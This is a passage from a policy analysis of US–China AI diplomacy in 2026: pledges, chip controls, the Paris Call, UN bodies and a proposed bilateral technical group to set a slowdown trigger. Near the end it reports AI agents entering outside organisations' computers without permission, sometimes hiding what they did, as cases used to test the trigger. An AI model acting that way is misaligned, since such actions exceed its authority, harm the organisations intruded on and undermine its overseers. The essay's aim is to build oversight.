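Even if both governments confirmed the promise, it would be hard to apply. It covers far more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but keeping humans "involved" is a weaker requirement than keeping them in "control". For example, an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's recommendation is involved in every decision. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.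 The promise also concerns the use of AI in war, so both countries could keep it while developing new models as fast as they can.

### What China has asked for

At both autumn summits, Xi publicly asked for cooperation on AI safety and Trump resisted, although Americans who oppose a slowdown often say that China would never agree to one. Headlines from the time reflect this split, with The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describing Xi urging safeguards in Washington while Trump resists curbs, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describing the same positions in November. The Chinese foreign ministry had already said in July that it was willing to carry out what the two presidents had agreed on AI, as Beijing News reported in *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026).

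These statements contain no request for anybody to slow down. Keeping AI "under human control" is compatible with almost any pace of development, and a country that is behind can easily call for restraint because it has less to lose if everyone holds back. Beijing's hostile response to Amodei's plan suggests that the Chinese government would welcome rules on safety but not a rule that preserved the American lead. This is an inference, as China has never published terms for a common pace.

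Some Chinese experts have gone further than their government. Jie Tang, founder of the AI developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and Brian Tse, head of the safety organisation Concordia AI, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI developer may do, with strong enforcement. In October 2025 Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of China's best-known computer scientists, signed a statement that comes much closer to pacing, since it asks for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

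Chinese specialists also follow the American debate directly. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai set out Anthropic's warnings about recursive self-improvement, so negotiators would not have to start by explaining why it might be dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell how much such experts, or the American employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, influence the people who decide.

### Chips as a bargaining matter

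Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. These controls both help and hinder a possible agreement.

They give Washington something to offer China, which wants more compute. The United States can supply it one shipment at a time and stop if China breaks the agreement. By a rough estimate using Gan's square-root rule, sales that raised China's compute from a ninth to a quarter of the American level would raise its research speed from a third to half of the American speed. An American president would have to decide whether verified restraint was worth losing that much of the lead, knowing that China would keep the chips already delivered if the agreement failed.

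The two countries would also disagree about the order of the steps, much as in the dispute over the Baruch Plan. China would want the chips before it opened its data centres, and the United States would want to inspect them first. Trading chips for inspections in small instalments would reduce the problem, because neither side would have much to lose at any one step.

So far the United States has used chip exports to bargain over issues other than AI. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with US export controls. It allowed them again in July during trade talks, and American officials linked the decision to China's supply of rare-earth magnets. If the United States gives up its best concession for magnets, it cannot offer it again in return for restraint on AI. After the US decision, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying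 the H20, and chip sales give the United States leverage only if China wants to buy.

China also resents the controls, which it sees as an American attempt to keep it behind, so an American proposal for a joint slowdown looks like another such attempt. Udinmwen points out that the United States was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies around the time of the Shenzhen talks. Mistrust extends to verification. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor", after American politicians had proposed that exported chips report their location. Location reports would help inspectors under an agreement that both sides had designed, but a country that must accept them as a condition of sale sees them as spying.

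Amodei defended the controls in a January 2026 essay, which Semafor summarised. He argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, partly by withholding chips, and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. On this view, the controls make room for a slowdown, and a rival with equal compute would have less reason to negotiate at all. But the two countries will deadlock over timing if the United States lifts the controls only after China agrees to a pace, and China will not discuss a pace while the controls remain. Any agreement will have to specify when the controls would ease and in exchange for what.

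### The Paris Call

With the two largest powers moving slowly, President Emmanuel Macron sought agreement among a smaller group. On 9 November 2026, about 50 leaders, executives and researchers joined a meeting at the Élysée Palace, many of them by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories, which were six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The list stayed open, and the next day the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI.

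The signatories made three main commitments:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse as well as loss of control, and publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- Developers will disclose what their models can do and the known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and install mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use.
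- All of them will share information about serious incidents and early warning signs, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The declaration's wording on training and internal use is its most valuable part, because most earlier promises dealt with release. But a company that installs a shutdown mechanism has not promised to use it in any particular situation. The declaration sets no deadlines, capability thresholds or common limit on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

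The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Companies that sell in the European Union must comply with the AI Act. The United States, which has more power over OpenAI and Anthropic than any other government, has set no mandatory standards for frontier models. Although Bessent took part in the meeting, the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. A frontier company that signed therefore accepted a limited obligation that its main competitors had not.

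In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version, the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification. The omission is odd, but it may be no more than a late edit, and no version explains who would verify what.

The Paris Call may matter more as a start. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), and both the United States and China belong to that group. But unlike the club of willing players that Schmidt and Ockenfels recommend, the Paris Call has no rewards or penalties to draw in the others. Seven weeks before it, on 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, as Le Monde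 Informatique reported in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France stayed out of that appeal.

### Amodei's ladder

The three levels of agreement that Amodei proposed in September can be used to measure the progress of this diplomacy. The table lists them from easiest to hardest and adds what each would require and the closest governments have come to it.

| Agreement | What each country gives up | What the other side would need to see | Nearest thing on record |
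|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Almost nothing it wants | Whether developers block such uses | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons |
| Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body | Some secrecy and some time | Test results, and proof that the tested model is the one released | The Paris Call, without the United States and China |
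| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Progress it could have made | How companies use their newest models internally | Nothing |

The United States and China have not fully reached even the easiest level. The 2024 statement names one use of AI that both reject, but only as a principle, not an enforceable ban. It is strange that they have no agreement on using AI to make biological weapons, because both belong to the convention that already forbids these weapons, however they are made. A new agreement would have to add duties for developers, such as keeping their models from helping anyone make such a weapon. Both governments would benefit, since a pandemic would harm both countries. As of early December, they have not written such an agreement, which suggests that conflicting interests are only part of the difficulty.

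Shared testing is harder because each side would have to reveal what its models can do, such as how well they carry out cyberattacks. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. The argument about China is weaker if each country runs an agreed set of tests on its own models and shares only the results, although each would then have to trust the other's results. The argument about the United States is incomplete because a treaty could also restrain China, which American regulation cannot do.

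Under a speed limit, the United States and China would both have to give up rapid AI progress that they badly want. Amodei, quoted by Huamani and Chan, argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer. But the superpowers in his missile analogy had roughly equal forces when they capped them, while the two countries' AI capabilities are unequal. If both sides halve their speed, the follower takes twice as long to reach the leader's present position. The limit therefore preserves the leader's advantage and delays the follower's chance to overtake, unless the follower can keep learning from the leader. This gives the United States good reason to like the idea and China good reason to ask for something in return, most obviously chips.

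Some proposals go beyond the ladder. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances by restricting both large training runs and dangerous research. Existing, safe uses of AI would continue. Verification is central to the draft because the parties would not trust each other. Whether such an agreement would be stable depends on the detection times and payoffs worked out earlier. Neither government has said anything to suggest that it is considering one. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement, and the autumn's meetings have produced at most a forum for discussing one.

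Chatham House expects lasting rules to emerge, if at all, only after a crisis in which doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating. RAND's exercises suggest that a crisis leaves too little time to negotiate, so the new dialogue could be most useful for drafting an agreement beforehand.

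## Which institutions could bring the parties together

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has said who would draft a common limit. That job calls for a convening body, an institution that can bring the necessary parties together and give their work a mandate. Many groups already do part of this. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, listed the summits, standards committees, safety institutes and industry groups where developers, governments and scientists now meet, and called each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

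### What a convening body needs

To produce a limit that the competitors would keep, a convening body needs:

- officials who can commit their governments, because otherwise the result is only advice
- scientists who have seen inside the companies, since METR's work at Anthropic showed that the public record can mislead
- companies that can speak freely, without fearing that a rival or a court will use what they say
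- both the United States and China, which by the panel's figures have about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers
- confidentiality, because a useful discussion of dangerous capabilities would also be useful to an attacker
- speed, because a limit can be obsolete before it applies
- legitimacy with states outside the room, which may later have to host inspectors or refuse to sell chips

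Small private meetings are quick and frank, but the countries left out have little reason to accept the result. Opening the meetings to every country would address this, but then no company would describe its unreleased models there.

### The UN's two AI bodies

The UN has the strongest claim to legitimacy. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with at most two from any one country or employer. It reviews existing research in an annual report and shorter briefs, and may not recommend policies. The Dialogue brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year. Both bodies may deal only with civilian AI, so neither could discuss inspecting a military data centre.

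A separate UN process covers military AI. The United States voted against a resolution that authorised three days of talks in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, although it had supported a similar resolution in 2024.

The United States also opposed the scientific panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the United States also said it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. China supported the panel but wanted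 it to treat capacity-building, or help for countries that lack the skills and computers to use AI, as a core issue.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against reducing the event to scripted national statements. It called for the first two sessions to produce, among other things, a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. The July session ended with a non-binding summary by the co-chairs.

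Priorities differed as well. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is a reasonable priority for a country with no frontier developer, but it means that a forum of all governments would probably spend most of its time on something other than the pace of AI development. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and growth.

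The UN is also slow. Governments agreed to create the panel in September 2024, and its first report came out 22 months later, in July 2026. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grew almost thirteenfold in that time. The panel can act faster now that it exists. By November it had issued a brief on capacity-building, and it has also described the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. It could therefore check whether a proposed test measures what it is supposed to, though it could not propose the limit itself.

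### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a "globally inclusive" framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) carries the wording. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what the framework would include:

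- safety measures that all countries have in common
- similar methods of testing models
- well-defined standards and safeguards
- minimum rules on transparency
- outside evaluators and overseers for the most advanced models
- help for countries that could not apply all this by themselves

Guterres also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on baselines for frontier systems and on ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Most of this was not new, since he had asked for the same baselines in July (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*), but the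 deadline had changed.

The deadline is softer than it first appears. In another passage that day, quoted by allAfrica, Guterres asked governments only to "begin discussions" on the framework. He leaves office at the end of December, and in late November the UN had not yet chosen his successor. The Dialogue's second and last scheduled session is in May 2027, six months before the framework would be due. But the co-chairs of that session already have a mandate to negotiate "common understandings" among governments, so nobody needs to create a new process first.

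None of the six elements limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Yet Guterres came close to defining pacing when he said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". A framework based on this statement would need a trigger and a limit. The French news agency AFP, in a report published by The Express Tribune, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. That may be too pessimistic about testing standards and incident reports, which place little burden on the leading countries, but it looks right about any limit on speed that originates at the UN, given how the United States has voted.

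### Smaller official groups

The International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit, only assesses the evidence. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, and the more than 100 experts who contributed had full control of the content. The countries included China but not the United States, which Time reported had declined to back the report. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two are unlikely to give governments conflicting accounts of the evidence, but a sceptical government may not see them as independent of each other.

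The network of national AI safety institutes has better technical access. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched it in November 2024. Its members compare methods by running the same tests on the same models, and some examine models before release. In late 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science. China is not a member. A network that included both American and Chinese testing bodies would be a natural place to draft a trigger, but this one was built among friendly governments that could share results.

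The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, and the G7 can get companies to report on how they manage risk. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023, developers publish answers to a common set of questions. The governments updated the questions in May 2026. A month later, at the G7 summit in Évian, leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' declarations did not mention the process. The G7 can evidently bring chief executives and heads of government together, but it does not include China.

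The bilateral dialogue that the White House announced in September is the only one of these groups limited to the two governments that matter most, and it has the authority the others lack. Neither government has said which scientists or companies would take part, and they have not published a joint text.

China and the United States are also building their own international groups. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, a year after China proposed it. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by June. Each group can move quickly because it excludes the main rival, but that also prevents it from setting a common pace for both powers. The groups could make coordination harder if other countries come to feel that joining one means opposing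 the other.

### Companies and scientists talking to each other

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum's staff publish guidance on testing and safety frameworks. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such exchanges carry little antitrust risk, and the Forum can conduct them quickly and in private.

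The industry group has no Chinese member, and it cannot protect its members from antitrust claims if they discuss a joint slowdown. The companies did not use it for their most important common promise so far, the White House Accord. An industry group would also be poorly suited to setting a limit, because its members would be deciding how much to restrain themselves.

Scientists from China and the West have met privately since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their best-known statement, from Beijing in March 2024, proposed red lines for AI development, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. So eminent scientists on both sides had agreed on a rule about recursive self-improvement more than two years before Amodei proposed his speed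 limit. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that others could verify.

Companies have joined such talks too. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023, and that officials knew about the meetings. Participants can propose an idea without committing anyone, and a government can deny involvement. For the same reason, the idea has no effect unless an official adopts it. Neither government has adopted the Beijing statement's rule on self-improvement.

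### The candidates compared

| Body | Members | Mandate | Recent output | Clearest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | Review evidence on civilian AI without recommending policy | First report in July 2026, brief in November | The United States voted against appointing it |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and others | Discuss civilian AI for up to two days a year | Co-chairs' summary of the July 2026 session | No commitments |
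| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, with advisers from 29 countries and three organisations | Review evidence on general-purpose AI | Second report, February 2026 | The United States did not back it |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Develop and compare tests | Joint tests of AI agents, 2025 | Chinese models' developers and testers are outside it |
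| OECD and G7 | Mostly rich democracies | Set principles and collect company reports | Updated questions for companies, May 2026 | G7 leaders did not mention the process in June |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large American developers | Share safety practices and warnings | Information-sharing agreement, 2025 | Companies made the September accord elsewhere |
| Unofficial dialogues | Chinese and Western scientists | None from any government | Shanghai statement, July 2025 | Neither government adopted the 2024 rule on self-improvement |
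| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Discuss risks and benefits, and run an incident channel | Announcement, September 2026 | No joint text |

The next table rates each body on the seven requirements. The ratings are judgements based on this record, and others could reasonably set some of them one step higher or lower.

| Body | Can commit governments | Access inside companies | Companies speak freely | US and China | Confidential | Fast | Legitimate elsewhere |
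|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| OECD and G7 | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
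| Frontier Model Forum | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unofficial dialogues | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| US–China dialogue | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

The bilateral dialogue has authority but lacks the experts from both countries who take part in the unofficial talks, which have no authority of their own. Together they meet every requirement at least partly except legitimacy with other states, which the UN can supply. A government that wanted a common limit could therefore do most of what is needed by connecting these existing groups, but nobody has asked them to work on the same text.

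### Proposals for new bodies

Many people would rather create a new institution. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. This model is attractive because it provides a permanent staff of inspectors who belong to no single government and can improve over decades. Governments are also familiar with it and know how to fund it.

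The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would mostly inspect countries other than the United States and China. Nuclear inspectors also have a definite quantity to look for, because they treat 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, but nobody knows the equivalent for AI. Even with that measure, inspectors can miss a lot. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting.

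Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each country's regulator enforced agreed standards. Members would not import products that used AI from uncertified countries or sell chips to those countries. Civil aviation has a similar system, in which international auditors examine national aviation authorities, and those authorities oversee the airlines. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter American or Chinese laboratories, which would remove one of the main objections to verification.

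An honest certifier would have to fail the United States, which has no mandatory standards for frontier models, and few countries would then boycott American AI. If the certifier lowered its standards to let the United States pass, the certificate would mean little. Auditors might also approve good laws that nobody enforced. A weaker version may be more practical. President Macron argued in a message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to get access to markets, and a group of large importers could try this without either superpower.

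A joint laboratory would change how the parties compete. In one version, modelled on the particle physics centre CERN, countries would pool money and compute for safety research and share the results. In another, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, only a single international laboratory would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI, so nobody would gain by cutting corners to finish first. Gan's model gives some support to this idea, since companies in it slow to the common pace once they all advance a shared frontier.

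A laboratory that built frontier models would help only if it had a monopoly, though. If companies went on building their own, it would be one more competitor, and in Gan's main case a fourth competitor pushes the others to full speed. A monopoly would take this work away from some of the most valuable companies in the world and give enormous power to whoever controlled the laboratory. A laboratory that did only safety research would be much easier to start, but Lewis Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed, and that companies might not trust it with their models.

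Other proposals would put compute under international control, by licensing large data centres or by owning the chips outright. Few companies make the chips, so compute is the one input that an organisation could realistically count and withhold. An organisation that limited the largest users but also supplied countries with little compute would have supporters well beyond the two superpowers. In Barbados, participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips used for AI, so that every country would have a basic level of access.

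Outright ownership has the same problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. The United States would have to hand over most of the world's AI compute before it could be sure that China was not hiding some. Companies would object as strongly, because most of these chips serve paying customers. A register of new chips, with no power to allocate them, would require governments and companies to give up less, and it could be expanded later.

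The two powers would have to agree on a great deal before any of the four proposed bodies could exist, so their agreement would have to begin elsewhere. The certifier and the safety laboratory come closest to being exceptions, because willing countries could set up small versions first.

### A technical group, worked through

If the two governments wanted a common trigger for slowing down, they could set up a technical group through the dialogue they announced in September. A one-page mandate would ask the group to draft a trigger, test it, and report in six months. It would also state that joining the group commits nobody to adopt the result, a condition that also applied to the seismologists who designed monitoring for the test ban. Switzerland, where American and Chinese officials first discussed AI in 2024, could chair and host the group. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI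 gap?* (2026) suggests Britain as a leader in a related effort to make national rules compatible, because Britain has strong safety researchers and talks to both sides. But Britain has joined Pax Silica, which might count against it in Beijing.

A group of eighteen people would be enough. Each of the two governments would name two officials, two scientists from public institutions and two company engineers. The other six members would be testing experts from other countries, chosen with the advice of the UN panel's co-chairs. Company engineers would discuss test methods but not prices, customers or release dates, and a government lawyer would attend to make sure they kept to these limits. Companies would share confidential information only with their own government.

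The group might begin with a draft like this. If AI agents enter an outside organisation's computers without permission, three teams test the model behind them: one American, one Chinese and one from the other countries. If enough teams find that the model does this again under agreed conditions, every frontier company in the United States and China stops using its newest models for AI research for 60 days.

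How many teams should have to agree? Suppose each team has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of judging a safe one to be dangerous, and that their errors are independent. The last column shows what happens if one team always reports that the model is safe, perhaps because its government doesn't want a slowdown.

| Teams that must agree | Dangerous model caught | Safe model condemned | Dangerous model caught if one team never objects |
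|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 27% | 96% |
| Any two | 90% | 3% | 64% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% | 0% |

If the teams examined ten safe models a year, the "any one" rule would have a 96% chance of needlessly stopping the industry at least once, compared with 25% for "any two". Requiring all three would let either government veto every slowdown. "Any two" is the obvious compromise, because neither government could force or block a slowdown alone. However, it catches only 64% of dangerous models, as the last column shows. It would also do worse than the table shows if the teams used similar methods and so made the same mistakes.

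The American government would be very unlikely to give a Chinese team an unreleased American model. Instead, each team could write its own sealed version of the test. The developer would run all three versions on its own premises while the teams from the other countries watched, and only the results would leave the building.

Before reporting, the group would test its draft against past incidents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would have met the first condition easily. Anthropic's models would have met it too, but the company found only four cases in about 141,000 transcripts, and many people would think it absurd to halt two countries' research over them. The experts would have to add a measure of severity, such as how many agents took part or whether they hid what they were doing. Sceptical officials would find a draft tested this way much harder to dismiss.

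The group would then hand over the wording of the trigger, the test instructions and the results of the trial. Each government would decide whether to adopt the rule under its own law, and the rule would take effect in both countries on the same day. The Chinese government could issue a regulation. The American president would need either a new statute or the Defense Production Act. Both governments could then present the test method at the UN Dialogue, where other countries could ask questions and adopt it.

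This plan fails at the first step if either president refuses to convene the group, and recent American votes at the UN suggest that the White House dislikes anything that looks like global governance. It might more readily accept a group convened by the two countries alone. If it still refuses, scientists could start the same work unofficially, as they did with the red lines, and have a tested draft ready in case a government wants one.

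### A few powers or all states

An agreement to limit AI development would be easier to reach if it started with only a few countries. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a limit that both kept would cover nearly all frontier development. Each additional country whose consent is required adds a chance of refusal. If each country independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be 98% for two countries, 90% for ten, and 14% for all 193 UN members. The UN General Assembly avoids this problem by voting, but its votes cannot force the United States to slow down.

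Guterres argued the opposite in Shanghai in July, saying that technology with such effects "must be shaped by all of humanity" (UN News' *Guterres* (2026)). In November he added that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. A catastrophe would harm people in those countries even though they had no say in the risk. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of El Salvador and Estonia to chair the Dialogue as an attempt to move power away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums.

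Including other countries may also make a rule easier to enforce. If two powers write a rule for themselves, other countries may see it as a way of keeping them behind and refuse to help enforce it. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and built nuclear weapons outside it. An AI company that disliked an agreed pace of development could move its data centres to a country that wouldn't enforce it. Small countries also have some leverage as customers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in November that the power to cut off a model in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale".

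Only the countries that can build frontier models need to agree on the limit, and including others would slow the negotiation without restraining anyone new. All countries can work on supporting measures. Chatham House thinks coalitions of states could agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories, incident reports that other countries can read, and tests in many languages. It describes these measures as technical rather than overtly political, and they would make any later agreement easier to extend.

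An agreement could be open to every state but take effect only when its members held more than 85% of the compute in the largest AI supercomputers. By the panel's figures, that would require both the United States and China to join. Other countries could join from the first day, and a share in the regional pools of compute would give them a reason to do so.
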